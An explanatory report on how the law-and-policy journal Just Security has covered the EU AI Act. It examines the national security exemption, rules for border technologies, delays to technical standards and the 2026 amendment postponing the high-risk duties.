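# Just Security's coverage of the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

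## What Just Security is, what the AI Act does, and how much the one has written about the other

Just Security is an online journal of law and policy at New York University (NYU) School of Law. It carries articles, podcasts and reference pages on national security, democracy and human rights, most of them by outside experts. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Only a handful of the journal's contributors have written directly about the Act. They have asked what gaps it leaves for armies, intelligence services and border guards, who fills in its technical details, and whether it helps or hinders the governance of AI in the United States and elsewhere.

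### An American journal of security law

Just Security launched on 23 September 2013, edited by two law professors, Ryan Goodman of NYU and Steve Vladeck of American University. NYU Law's announcement, *New blog Just Security to launch, led by Ryan Goodman*, described a blog on law, rights and U.S. national security policy for officials, legislators, foreign policy experts and journalists. According to Michael Orey's *Broadening the Conversation* (2022), much of the early coverage was about American drone strikes, and the editors wanted a wider range of voices on such questions than the usual ones from the military and the intelligence agencies. Contributors have included human rights advocates, former judges, military lawyers and former senior lawyers from the Obama administration. Tess Bridgeman, one of those Obama administration lawyers, became co-editor in chief with Goodman in 2020.

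Since 2018 the journal has been based at the Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research institute within the law school, and the center's *Mission* statement still counts Just Security among its activities. The journal's funders include Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Open Society Foundations and the law school. Just Security's *About Us* page describes the journal as editorially independent and non-partisan, and attributes every view on the site to its individual author, writing in a personal capacity. Just Security therefore has no position of its own on the AI Act, and the people who have published there may disagree about it.

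Just Security declared AI a priority fairly late. On 6 January 2025, *Announcing Just Security's Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies Initiative* (Bridgeman and Goodman, 2025) named Brianna Rosen as the initiative's first director. Rosen, a former White House national security official, had written for the site since 2021 and had advised the U.S. and British governments on AI governance. The initiative was to start with a series of talks for officials, researchers and people from industry, run jointly with Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government.

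Rosen no longer runs the initiative. The *Brianna Rosen* page at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where she is now a research director, lists the directorship as a past post. Just Security's *Brianna Rosen* page lists her as an executive editor, a title the site also gives to regular contributors. It is unclear who directs the initiative now. Just Security's *Masthead* lists a junior fellow for emerging technology and AI, but no director for the initiative.

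### What the AI Act does

*An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski, 2026) explains that the Act takes its basic design from European product safety law, which requires a manufacturer to show that a lift or a toy meets certain requirements before selling it. The AI Act puts a similar burden on the *provider*, the company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the EU market. The burden grows with the risk. City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* (2024), a critical commentary, names the four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

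The AI Act bans unacceptable practices, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that reads people's emotions at work or in school. A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, extends the ban to AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented and to child sexual abuse material, according to *EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026).

*High-risk systems* are legal but subject to the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as sensitive (such as hiring, policing or border control) or if it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Most of the Act's text concerns this tier.

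Limited-risk systems have transparency duties under Article 50. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. These duties start in early August 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, have almost no obligations.

A separate chapter covers *general-purpose AI models*. A model is the trained component, such as a large language model, and a system combines a model with an interface and other software so that people can use it. One model can be part of thousands of systems, such as a customer-service chatbot and a tool that ranks job applicants. The tiers above classify systems by their purpose, so they are a poor fit for a model that has no single purpose. Kaminski notes that the drafters added the general-purpose provisions later and that these depart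 from the rest of the framework. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The most capable models count as posing *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

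Enforcement is split the same way. National market surveillance authorities police most systems, while the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises providers of general-purpose models and can fine them. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, national authorities can ask the Commission to act, companies further down the supply chain can complain, and a scientific panel can warn the AI Office about risks.

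The Act's definition of an AI system is open to some argument. A contribution to Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, interprets Article 3 as covering machine learning but not software that follows fixed rules. Under that interpretation, some of the automated risk scoring at borders falls outside the Act regardless of its exemptions. The largest exemption, Article 2(3), excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

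The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, which helps explain why the chapter on general-purpose AI looks like an addition. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. Its duties apply in stages, and the AI Omnibus has since postponed those for high-risk systems.

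### How much the journal has published on it

Just Security publishes a great deal about AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* tag held 397 entries in the autumn of 2026. The editors also keep a curated archive of AI articles since 2020, which held 187 entries by a hand count in late November 2026.

Only one title in the archive names the AI Act or the EU: Petra Molnar's *EU's AI Act Falls Short on Protecting Rights at Borders* (20 December 2023). By comparison, eleven titles contain "China" or "Chinese" and twelve contain "Trump". Even among titles about foreign AI rules, China has two to the EU's one: Nanda Min Htin's on regulating open-source models (May 2025) and Mollie Feng's on AI companions (August 2026).

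Titles are a crude measure because an article can discuss the Act at length without naming it in the title. Ignacio Cofone's "The Handover of AI Standard-Setting" (June 2026) uses the Act as its leading example. Other articles mention it briefly while discussing American policy, Chinese policy, military AI or an international summit.

The site's subject tags catch some of these, because editors tag an article for what is in it as well as for what it is called. On 2 December 2026 Just Security's *European Union* tag held 248 entries. Of 168 that a count covered, nine concern AI, judging by the title or the one-line summary beneath it. None of the nine names the AI Act in either place. Two are a series page and the AI archive itself, which leaves seven:

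| Date | Author or guest | Title | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2023 | Bishop Garrison | Regulating Artificial Intelligence Requires Balancing Rights, Innovation | U.S. leadership on AI |
| 26 July 2023 | Faiza Patel and Ivey Dyson | The Perils and Promise of AI Regulation | Congress after ChatGPT |
| 2 February 2024 | Robert Trager (podcast) | How Should the World Regulate Artificial Intelligence? | National approaches and cooperation |
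| 16 December 2024 | Brianna Rosen | The AI Presidency | U.S. policy under Trump and global governance |
| 9 February 2026 | Ignacio Cofone | Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction | Existing law and new AI capabilities |
| 30 June 2026 | Ignacio Cofone | The Handover of AI Standard-Setting | Who writes the standards for AI |
| 6 August 2026 | Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly | A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks | Canada's AI strategy |

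Two of these articles appeared in 2023, two in 2024, none in 2025 and three in 2026. The 80 entries outside the count are mostly from before mid-2022, but about a dozen date from the second half of 2023, when the negotiations were reaching a decisive stage. Those dozen may include a few more articles on AI, and Molnar's article also dates from those months. The 12 latest entries under Just Security's smaller *European Commission* tag, as of 30 August 2026, include two on AI, both already in the table.

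Just Security published nothing about AI under its "European Union" tag in 2025, even though the Act's first bans began to apply that year, the Commission received the finished Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the duties for those models took effect. Entries under the tag that year mainly covered Ukraine, Bosnia and the Trump administration's dealings with Europe.

Just Security has covered other European technology law, so a general lack of interest in the subject is not the explanation either. Three of the 168 entries mention the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in the title or summary. They cover online extremism, researchers' access to platform data and the EU's investigation of Meta, all subjects close to the journal's older concerns with speech, disinformation and extremism. Much of the AI Act is further from those concerns, because it is largely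 a law about putting products on a market, and Article 2(3) excludes national security, the field Just Security was founded to cover. An expert on national security law will naturally look first at the limits of the Act's scope. This is an inference from the titles and the journal's history, since the editors have not explained their choices, but it fits what they have published.

Readers who want to know how the Act treats migrants, police surveillance or the security services, or how Europe figures in American arguments about AI, will find informed and often sharply critical writing on the site. A company trying to comply with the Act will find little. Cooper and colleagues, who write for such companies, cover postponed deadlines, the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, information-sharing along the supply chain, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of a single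 article. No title in the archive suggests coverage of this kind. None mentions the duties of general-purpose model providers either, although the archive has plenty on the companies that build such models, written from a Washington perspective.

Molnar wrote the journal's one headline article on the AI Act twelve days after the political deal, before the final text was public. Molnar acknowledged that it remained to be seen which border technologies would count as high-risk and what exactly the bans would cover. The article's claims therefore need checking against the text that followed. No later title in the archive names the Act, whether for Parliament's vote, its entry into force or the 2026 amendment.

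## Exemptions for national security and the military, and the rules at borders

Molnar's criticism of the AI Act raises the question of how much European security and border work the Act covers. Most of the answer is in Article 2(3).

### What Article 2(3) excludes

The national security exemption is a single paragraph in Article 2 of the AI Act. It leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and exempts AI systems to the extent that they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also exempts systems that have not been placed on the EU market if their output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

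The exemption depends on a system's purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved. A private contractor that analyses satellite images for a defence ministry is as exempt as the ministry. By the same logic, an army is exempt only when it uses a system for military, defence or national security purposes.

The word "exclusively" is harder to apply, because the same software often has several uses. The AI Act addresses this in *Recital 24*. (Recitals explain a law's articles and help courts interpret them, but create no duties of their own.) If a police force or an aid agency takes over a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies to the new use, and the new user must make sure the system complies. A company that sells one system for both military and civilian purposes must also comply with the Act. But the Act doesn't cover an army's use of that system for military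 purposes, or its military use of a product built for civilians.

In practice, the word "exclusively" mainly restricts companies that sell to both security agencies and other customers. It does little to restrict the agencies, because their national security uses stay outside the Act even when the product has other uses.

### One facial recognition tool, four users

Suppose that a company builds a facial recognition tool for an army, and that three other public bodies then adopt it.

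| User | Use | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Identifying enemy fighters in drone footage | No. The purpose is military. |
| Intelligence service | Tracing a suspected foreign spy | No. The purpose is national security, even if a contractor runs the tool. |
| Police force | Finding a murder suspect | Yes. The police must make sure that the tool complies. |
| Border guard | Identifying travellers at a crossing | Yes. The Act lists this use as high-risk. |

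Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification (here, matching faces on live cameras against a database) in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in certain listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve the use beforehand. With that approval, police could use live facial recognition on a railway station's cameras to find a murder suspect, but not a shoplifter. The ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, but the Act classifies them as high-risk.

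The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of worked examples, classifies live facial recognition at border crossings as high-risk. The high-risk entry does not cover software that only checks whether a passport is genuine. The classification has limited force for now because the AI Omnibus has postponed the duties for such uses to December 2027. The ban on live identification by police has applied since February 2025.

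A harder case is a border guard who uses the tool to look for someone the intelligence service has flagged as a terrorist. A government could classify that search as national security and the next traveller's identity check as border control, even though the same officer uses the same camera and software for both.

### Molnar's argument about borders

Molnar argues in Just Security that the Act fails to protect people on the move, and discloses having campaigned for stronger rules as part of a coalition of academics and civil society groups. Some of the argument's five premises have held up better than others.

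Molnar begins with the harm done by border technologies, including drones over the Mediterranean, biometric data collection in refugee camps without consent, algorithms that replace visa officers, and AI lie detectors. When such a tool makes a mistake, it may be unclear who is responsible or how the person affected can challenge the result. Molnar cites research by Geoffrey Boyce and Samuel Chambers that documented a threefold increase in deaths at the U.S.-Mexico frontier as the "smart border" expanded and migrants took more dangerous routes. This evidence concerns border surveillance in general more than AI, and it does not show how much of the increase the technology caused.

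Still, EU lawmakers accepted the basic concern. In Verfassungsblog's *Regulating AI at Europe's Borders* (2024), the legal scholar Niovi Vavoula points to a recital that describes the people affected as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions. Vavoula also notes that software could make these very discretionary decisions more consistent, a possible benefit that Molnar leaves out.

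Molnar's next premise is that the deal banned none of these technologies. The final text has no ban specific to migration, so this was correct. It lists four high-risk uses instead:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- assessing the risk that a traveller poses;
- helping officials to examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents.

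The list turned out to cover much of what the article criticizes. The European Commission includes surveillance towers and drones that alert patrols, as well as maritime surveillance on the high seas, unless the system serves only navigation safety or search and rescue. Being on the list does not make a tool lawful, because the AI Act (2024) covers these uses only in so far as other EU or national law permits them. The Act's general bans also apply at borders, so a visa-scoring system would be illegal if it amounted to social scoring.

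According to Vavoula, the European Parliament tried to classify software that forecasts migration as high-risk, but the final list leaves it out, as Molnar had feared. The Commission's examples confirm that forecasting from aggregate data is outside the list if nobody is identifiable. Molnar warned that predictive tools could help border forces carry out pushbacks, which means illegally turning people back. Frontex, the EU's border agency, had shown an interest in such tools in an AI strategy published in November 2023.

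A small difference in a system's output can determine whether it is high-risk. Suppose software reads licence plates and notices that a car has taken unusually long between two points. If it reports the driver as a likely irregular migrant, it is high-risk. If it only sends the car to a general lane for a technical inspection, it is not, and the Commission says this holds even if guards then routinely check the passengers. An authority could therefore avoid the high-risk label and get much of the same practical result by describing the output differently.

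High-risk status is also less strict than it sounds. In this field, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. They can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people. Vavoula thought it likely that most migration systems would avoid high-risk status this way, but the Commission's examples suggest that fewer will. Systems that translate interviews or sort files can qualify for the exemption, but those that give a named traveller a risk score or issue alerts that send out patrols cannot.

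The AI Act normally requires two trained people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Vavoula points out that a false match in these areas can lead to detention or deportation.

Molnar's third premise, that the ban on emotion recognition covers only work and education, has held up completely. A border guard may use software to judge whether a traveller is lying, subject to the high-risk rules, although an employer may not use it to infer whether a worker is angry. One of the Commission's examples is a system that analyses a traveller's answers and body language during an airport interview and gives the officer a "credibility indicator". Vavoula argues that the Act should have banned all emotion recognition, because facial expressions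 vary between cultures and are not reliable evidence of what people feel. This seems to me the best argument for a ban at the border, because if it is right, risk management and good record-keeping will not make a lie detector reliable.

The fourth premise is that the national security exemption can cover migration tools. The final text makes the exemption harder to apply to these tools than Molnar feared. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether a traveller poses a "security risk", so lawmakers clearly meant the Act to cover ordinary security screening at borders. To use the exemption, a government would have to argue that a particular system, or a particular use of it, served only national security. Some governments may try this because the Act does not define national security.

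Two other provisions, which Molnar could not yet have read in their final form, support the article's conclusion better than the exemption does. One keeps police and migration systems out of the public part of the EU database, where most high-risk systems are registered. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the official online text of the registration rules, they go into a non-public section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. The entries there contain less information, and Vavoula notes that they omit the training data and the summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment. A rejected asylum seeker therefore cannot look up which system the authorities used.

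Police lobbying may have contributed to this secrecy. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, quotes an internal document on the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to the document, the board's lobbying led to "important changes" in the member states' negotiating position, including on exceptions to the mandatory publication of police AI systems.

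The other provision concerns the EU's large databases on travellers, visas, asylum seekers and criminal records. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, AI components in place before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. The Article 5 bans apply in the meantime, so Statewatch overstates the delay when it calls it a total exemption until 2030. Vavoula illustrates why the delay still matters with the example of a shared statistics repository that is likely to use AI on anonymised data. Data protection law does not cover anonymised data, so until 2030 the repository might have no supervision under either law.

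The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act without closing any of these gaps. It leaves Article 2(3), the list of migration uses, the non-public register and the 2030 date unchanged, and its new bans do not concern borders. It also reduces the information providers must register when they decide that a listed system is not high-risk.

Molnar's last premise is that weak European rules encourage other governments to do little, a pessimistic version of the Brussels effect (the spread of EU rules beyond the EU). The evidence for this is thin. Molnar points out that President Biden's executive order on AI had no framework for border technologies, but Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, more than five weeks before the EU deal. Molnar also notes that migration would be a major issue in the approaching US election, which could explain American inaction without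 any influence from Brussels.

### Should security agencies meet the same baseline?

Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey, American civil liberties lawyers, made a broader argument in Just Security the same month. Their article *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations* criticises Biden's order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and a draft policy for federal agencies. Both set standards for the government's use of AI but largely exempted national security bodies, including significant parts of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

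Patel and Toomey want these agencies to meet the same baseline as the rest of the government: independent evaluation, testing in real conditions, steps against discrimination, staff training, consultation and a remedy for people harmed. Any changes to that baseline would have to be narrow, transparent and justified by a specific security need.

Their case rests on the agencies' record. In 2017 the DHS inspector general criticised five social media monitoring pilots for not measuring whether they worked. Police use of facial recognition had led to six reported false arrests of Black people. These examples support the demand for good testing, because a tool that does not work does not improve security. They provide less evidence about foreign intelligence or military uses, where the public knows little about results.

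The article does not discuss the EU, so the comparison with Article 2(3) is this report's own. The AI Act would cover some of the programmes that worry Patel and Toomey, because it exempts purposes rather than whole agencies. It classes police facial recognition and risk scores for travellers as high-risk uses. For exempt uses, however, the Act is further from their proposal than a modified baseline would be, because it sets no baseline and Article 2(3) does not require a government to disclose when it relies on the exemption.

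The EU may also lack the power to do what Patel and Toomey ask of the U.S. government. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act gives this as a reason for the exemption. This is a good argument against EU rules for intelligence services, but not against having rules at all, because national parliaments can write them.

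The need for secrecy is a more practical difficulty. Recital 24 refers to the "operational needs" of national security work, and publishing how well a tool detects foreign agents could help those agents evade it. This risk is a better reason to choose auditors carefully and keep some findings secret than to have no audit. Patel and Toomey suggest an independent body like the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes. The AI Act's non-public register is a modest example of supervision without publication.

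Defenders of the exemption can also reply that other law still applies. Recital 24 treats international law as the more suitable framework for lethal force. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and a contribution to Verfassungsblog cites *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights limited the use of facial recognition in public places. But human rights law is a poor substitute for the AI Act's high-risk duties, which are meant to catch faults before anyone uses the system. A court usually hears a human rights case after the harm, and only if the person affected knows about the system.

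### The conflict with earlier case law

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption may conflict with EU law. The article relies on *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. The Court held that national security measures fall outside EU law only when the state acts entirely on its own. If a government imposes duties on private companies, such as keeping customers' data, EU law applies even when the aim is national security.

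Article 2(3) drops that distinction by exempting every type of entity. According to Vogiatzoglou, member states had tried to add almost the same wording to a proposed privacy regulation in 2021, after the judgment. Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which overrides an ordinary regulation such as the AI Act, and concludes that the exemption "arguably" goes against that case law.

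The hedge is sensible because the judgment concerned companies that the state had forced to act, not companies that choose to sell software to an army. Lawmakers can also decide how far a new regulation extends, and the judgment does not obviously require them to regulate military AI. The objection is stronger where a government compels a private company to run an AI system on its customers' data. As of December 2024, the Court had not ruled on the exemption.

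The older judgment still has some effect in the meantime through data protection law, because the Court's narrow interpretation still governs that law's own national security exclusion. Vogiatzoglou argues that if an intelligence service trains a system on data that an internet provider collected, data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply even though the AI Act does not.

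Vogiatzoglou's other objection is that nobody can reliably separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. The Court's definitions of the two overlap, and terrorism can fall under both. They differ mainly in degree. A threat to national security is serious and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. A judge might be able to apply that test to a past event, but a company cannot apply it to a product it has yet to sell. Intelligence services and police also increasingly work together and share tools, as in the case of the border guard looking for a flagged terrorist.

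Vogiatzoglou nevertheless doubts that the exemption will matter much in practice. Security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers, and a supplier that serves both police and intelligence services would have to maintain two versions of a product to benefit from the exemption. Building one compliant version may be cheaper, in which case the exemption would be mostly "a power play" by the member states. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company that sells only to armies and intelligence services. Governments could also stretch the meaning of "national security". Vogiatzoglou gives the example of the Pegasus spyware scandal, in which governments invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight.

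## Who fills in the Act's detail, and when its duties apply

Even where the AI Act clearly applies, a provider may not know exactly what it has to do. The Act states most of its duties in general terms and leaves the technical detail to other documents, some of which are late.

Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy. No single figure would suit both a tool that ranks job applicants and one that matches faces, so the Act gives none. The detail is meant to come from *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume that the system meets the duties the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A provider may ignore the standard, but must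 then show by other means that its system complies. For general-purpose models, a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail for now, but it has a weaker legal effect.

### Cofone on companies that write their own rules

Ignacio Cofone's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) argues that companies have taken over the work the Act gave to the standards bodies, which missed their August 2025 deadline. A provider preparing for the Act therefore has to decide for itself what counts as adequate testing or human review, and it records the decision in its compliance file. If someone later complains, that file may be all a court or regulator has to judge the system by, so providers end up "setting the standards that their own systems are then measured against".

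Cofone illustrates this with a government agency that uses AI to screen for fraud, with no standard for an acceptable rate of false alarms. To use invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and that the software flags 1,000 claims, of which 400 are fraudulent and 600 honest. The vendor can report that the software wrongly flags only 0.6% of honest claimants, while a critic can report that 60% of the people it flags are innocent. Both figures are correct, so whoever chooses the measure largely decides whether the system looks acceptable.

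The article's real-world example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm to look for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with parents from immigrant backgrounds. Cofone argues that no published standard existed for error rates or human review, so nothing outside the agency forced a correction before the harm built up. The scandal illustrates what can happen without a benchmark, but it is weaker evidence that a benchmark would have prevented the harm, since the agency discriminated even though discrimination was already illegal.

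Cofone attributes the missing standards mainly to a gap between engineers and lawyers. Engineers who work on AI safety think about how systems fail and how to test them, while lawyers think about who is responsible and what process people are owed. Few people know both fields well, and the hardest questions for a standard involve both. Cofone also says that the standards bodies are often underfunded and that the companies represented in their working groups have an incentive to keep the wording loose.

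Cofone's main example is Articles 14 and 15 of the Act. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements can conflict if the system that performs best under Article 15 is one that nobody can effectively oversee. The provider could then choose a slightly less accurate system that staff can understand, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, not the highest possible one. But the Act doesn't specify how much accuracy the provider may give up, so for now the provider decides.

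The American parallel is job testing. Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities but leaves "disparity" undefined, and guidelines from 1978 supplied the definition. Under their best-known rule of thumb, a test is suspect if one group passes at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group. If 60% of men and 42% of women pass, the ratio is 0.7, and the employer may have to show that the test predicts job performance. The guidelines were written with paper-and-pencil tests in mind, and Cofone notes that neither Congress nor the federal employment commission has written an equivalent for machine learning.

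This comparison supports Cofone's case by showing how useful a specific public rule can be, since anyone with the pass rates can check the ratio, whatever kind of software produced them. But it also weakens the case, because lawyers and testing experts overcame the differences between their professions when government agencies gave them the job. That makes me doubt that vocabulary is the main obstacle in Europe. Cofone infers the problem from the wording of laws and offers no evidence from inside the standards committees about why they were late.

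### Would standards on time have made much difference?

Cofone's argument is still mostly a forecast when applied to the AI Act. The high-risk duties did not yet apply when the article appeared, and the earliest now start in December 2027, so no court can yet have used a provider's own paperwork to decide whether the provider met them. If good standards arrive before then, the paperwork may never become as important as Cofone expects.

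Private companies would have had a large influence on the standards in any case. CEN and CENELEC, the two European organisations doing most of this work, are private associations with industry experts on their committees, although Cofone begins by describing the standard-setters as public bodies. In *How Should the World Regulate Artificial Intelligence?*, Just Security's podcast of February 2024, Robert Trager of Oxford University said that industry knows far more about AI than governments do, so governments have to learn from industry, which gives companies influence over the rules.

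Still, an industry-influenced standard is better than a company's private compliance file, because competitors, consumer groups and trade unions can object to a draft standard, and the Commission can refuse to list a bad one in the Official Journal. A compliance file may stay inside the company until an authority asks for it. So the delay removed some of the checks on existing private influence.

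A finished standard might also leave open the most difficult question, which is how many false accusations are too many. It could require the fraud-screening agency to report both the 0.6% and the 60%, broken down by ethnic group, without setting a limit. Setting one is a political judgement about how to treat claimants, and it is not obvious that engineers and company representatives should make it.

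The problem is also narrower than Cofone suggests, because the effect of a missing standard under the AI Act depends on the type of system. A provider of biometric systems must normally get an outside assessment if there is no harmonised standard to apply. The AI Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has a similar rule for AI in regulated products. Where product law lets a manufacturer that follows standards skip the outside assessor, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the Act's high-risk requirements. A missing standard can therefore mean more outside control in these areas. Cofone's worry applies mainly to the other listed uses, such as hiring, education, public benefits and much of policing, where providers assess themselves whether or not a standard exists.

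The final Act's duties are binding, and authorities can investigate and fine providers. Taken literally, then, Trager was wrong when he said on the podcast that enforcement of the Act, and checking whether companies had met its requirements, were "in many cases" voluntary. He may have been thinking of this self-assessment, since for many high-risk systems nobody outside the company has to check anything before the product goes on sale.

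If the standards bodies fail to deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* itself, a fallback that Cofone's article does not discuss. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following the standards. Having the Commission write them would return the work to a public authority, but the Commission would face the same shortage of people who understand both law and engineering.

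Cofone proposes that legal and technical staff draft each provision together, instead of one group reviewing the other's text, and that research funders encourage frameworks both professions can use. Both proposals are sensible, though Cofone concedes that neither would close the gap alone. Joint drafting comes too late for Articles 14 and 15, but it could still improve the Commission's guidelines and any common specifications. Neither proposal does much about the companies' incentive to keep standards vague. Paying for consumer groups and independent engineers to take part in the committees would address that more directly.

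Cofone's test for a good rule is more useful than either remedy. A rule passes if a regulator can use it to judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices, which is true of the four-fifths rule but not of "an appropriate level of accuracy."

### The new timetable

Cofone's article, published on 30 June 2026, mentions the postponement of the high-risk duties only as a Commission proposal, although the proposal had nearly become law by then.

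The European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the readiness of the standards, with final dates by which the duties would apply even without them. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament preferred fixed dates for predictability and adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 7 May. Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June, the day before Cofone's article came out. According to the law firm Garrigues, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

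The dates below come from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and from the amendment as the Official Journal published it.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the AI Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
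| General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2026 as the original date for both high-risk groups, but the Act always gave regulated products an extra year.

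According to the recitals of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the delay was justified because standards, guidance and many of the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late. Starting on time would have raised compliance costs without giving companies a reliable way to comply. This is a reasonable argument, especially for small companies, which can't easily pay lawyers to guess what a future standard will require. It also answers part of Cofone's complaint, because a company that does not yet have to certify its system has less need to invent the test.

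Because of the delay, people the systems are used on, such as job applicants and benefit claimants, have to wait 16 months longer for protections that lawmakers had already agreed on, while the systems remain in use. Other law, including data protection and discrimination law, still applies, but much of it helps only after something has gone wrong.

A less obvious drawback of the postponement is that it gives companies another 12 or 16 months to qualify for the Act's exemption for older systems. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The AI Omnibus explains that this exemption covers later copies of the same product as well as those already sold. A company could sell the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling the same design to private employers for years without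 meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies that update their software often will find the exemption less useful.

This seems to me a stronger objection to the delay than the wait itself. It also makes Cofone's problem worse in one respect, because even a good standard that arrives on time may have no effect on an exempt system.

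The fixed dates were an improvement on the Commission's proposal. If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, companies on the standards committees would have had a reason to work slowly. Now slow work gains them nothing unless lawmakers postpone the duties again. Lawmakers may find it hard to convince companies that they won't, since they have already done it once.

### The rules for general-purpose models

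The AI Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models alone, and Just Security's contributors have paid them little attention.

Article 53 sets out the duties for every provider, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Free and open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from Article 53's duties to document the model and inform companies that build on it.

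Under the Act as amended, a model is still presumed to pose systemic risk once the computing used to train it passes 10^25 operations. Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. With 15 trillion tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters comes to about 6 × 10^24, which is under the threshold, while one with 400 billion parameters comes to 3.6 × 10^25, which is well over it. The provider of a model over the threshold must notify the Commission but can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

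A regulator can check the threshold without relying on the company's opinion of its own model, which is what Cofone wants in a rule. But computing power is only a rough sign of danger, and better training methods can produce a more capable model with fewer operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and designate individual models below it.

The duties are much less exact, and the Code of Practice is supposed to explain them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts drafted with many interested groups. The Code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53. Its third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the most capable models.

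By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the general-purpose AI code of practice, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does, and ALLAI expects companies that refuse to sign to face more scrutiny and paperwork.

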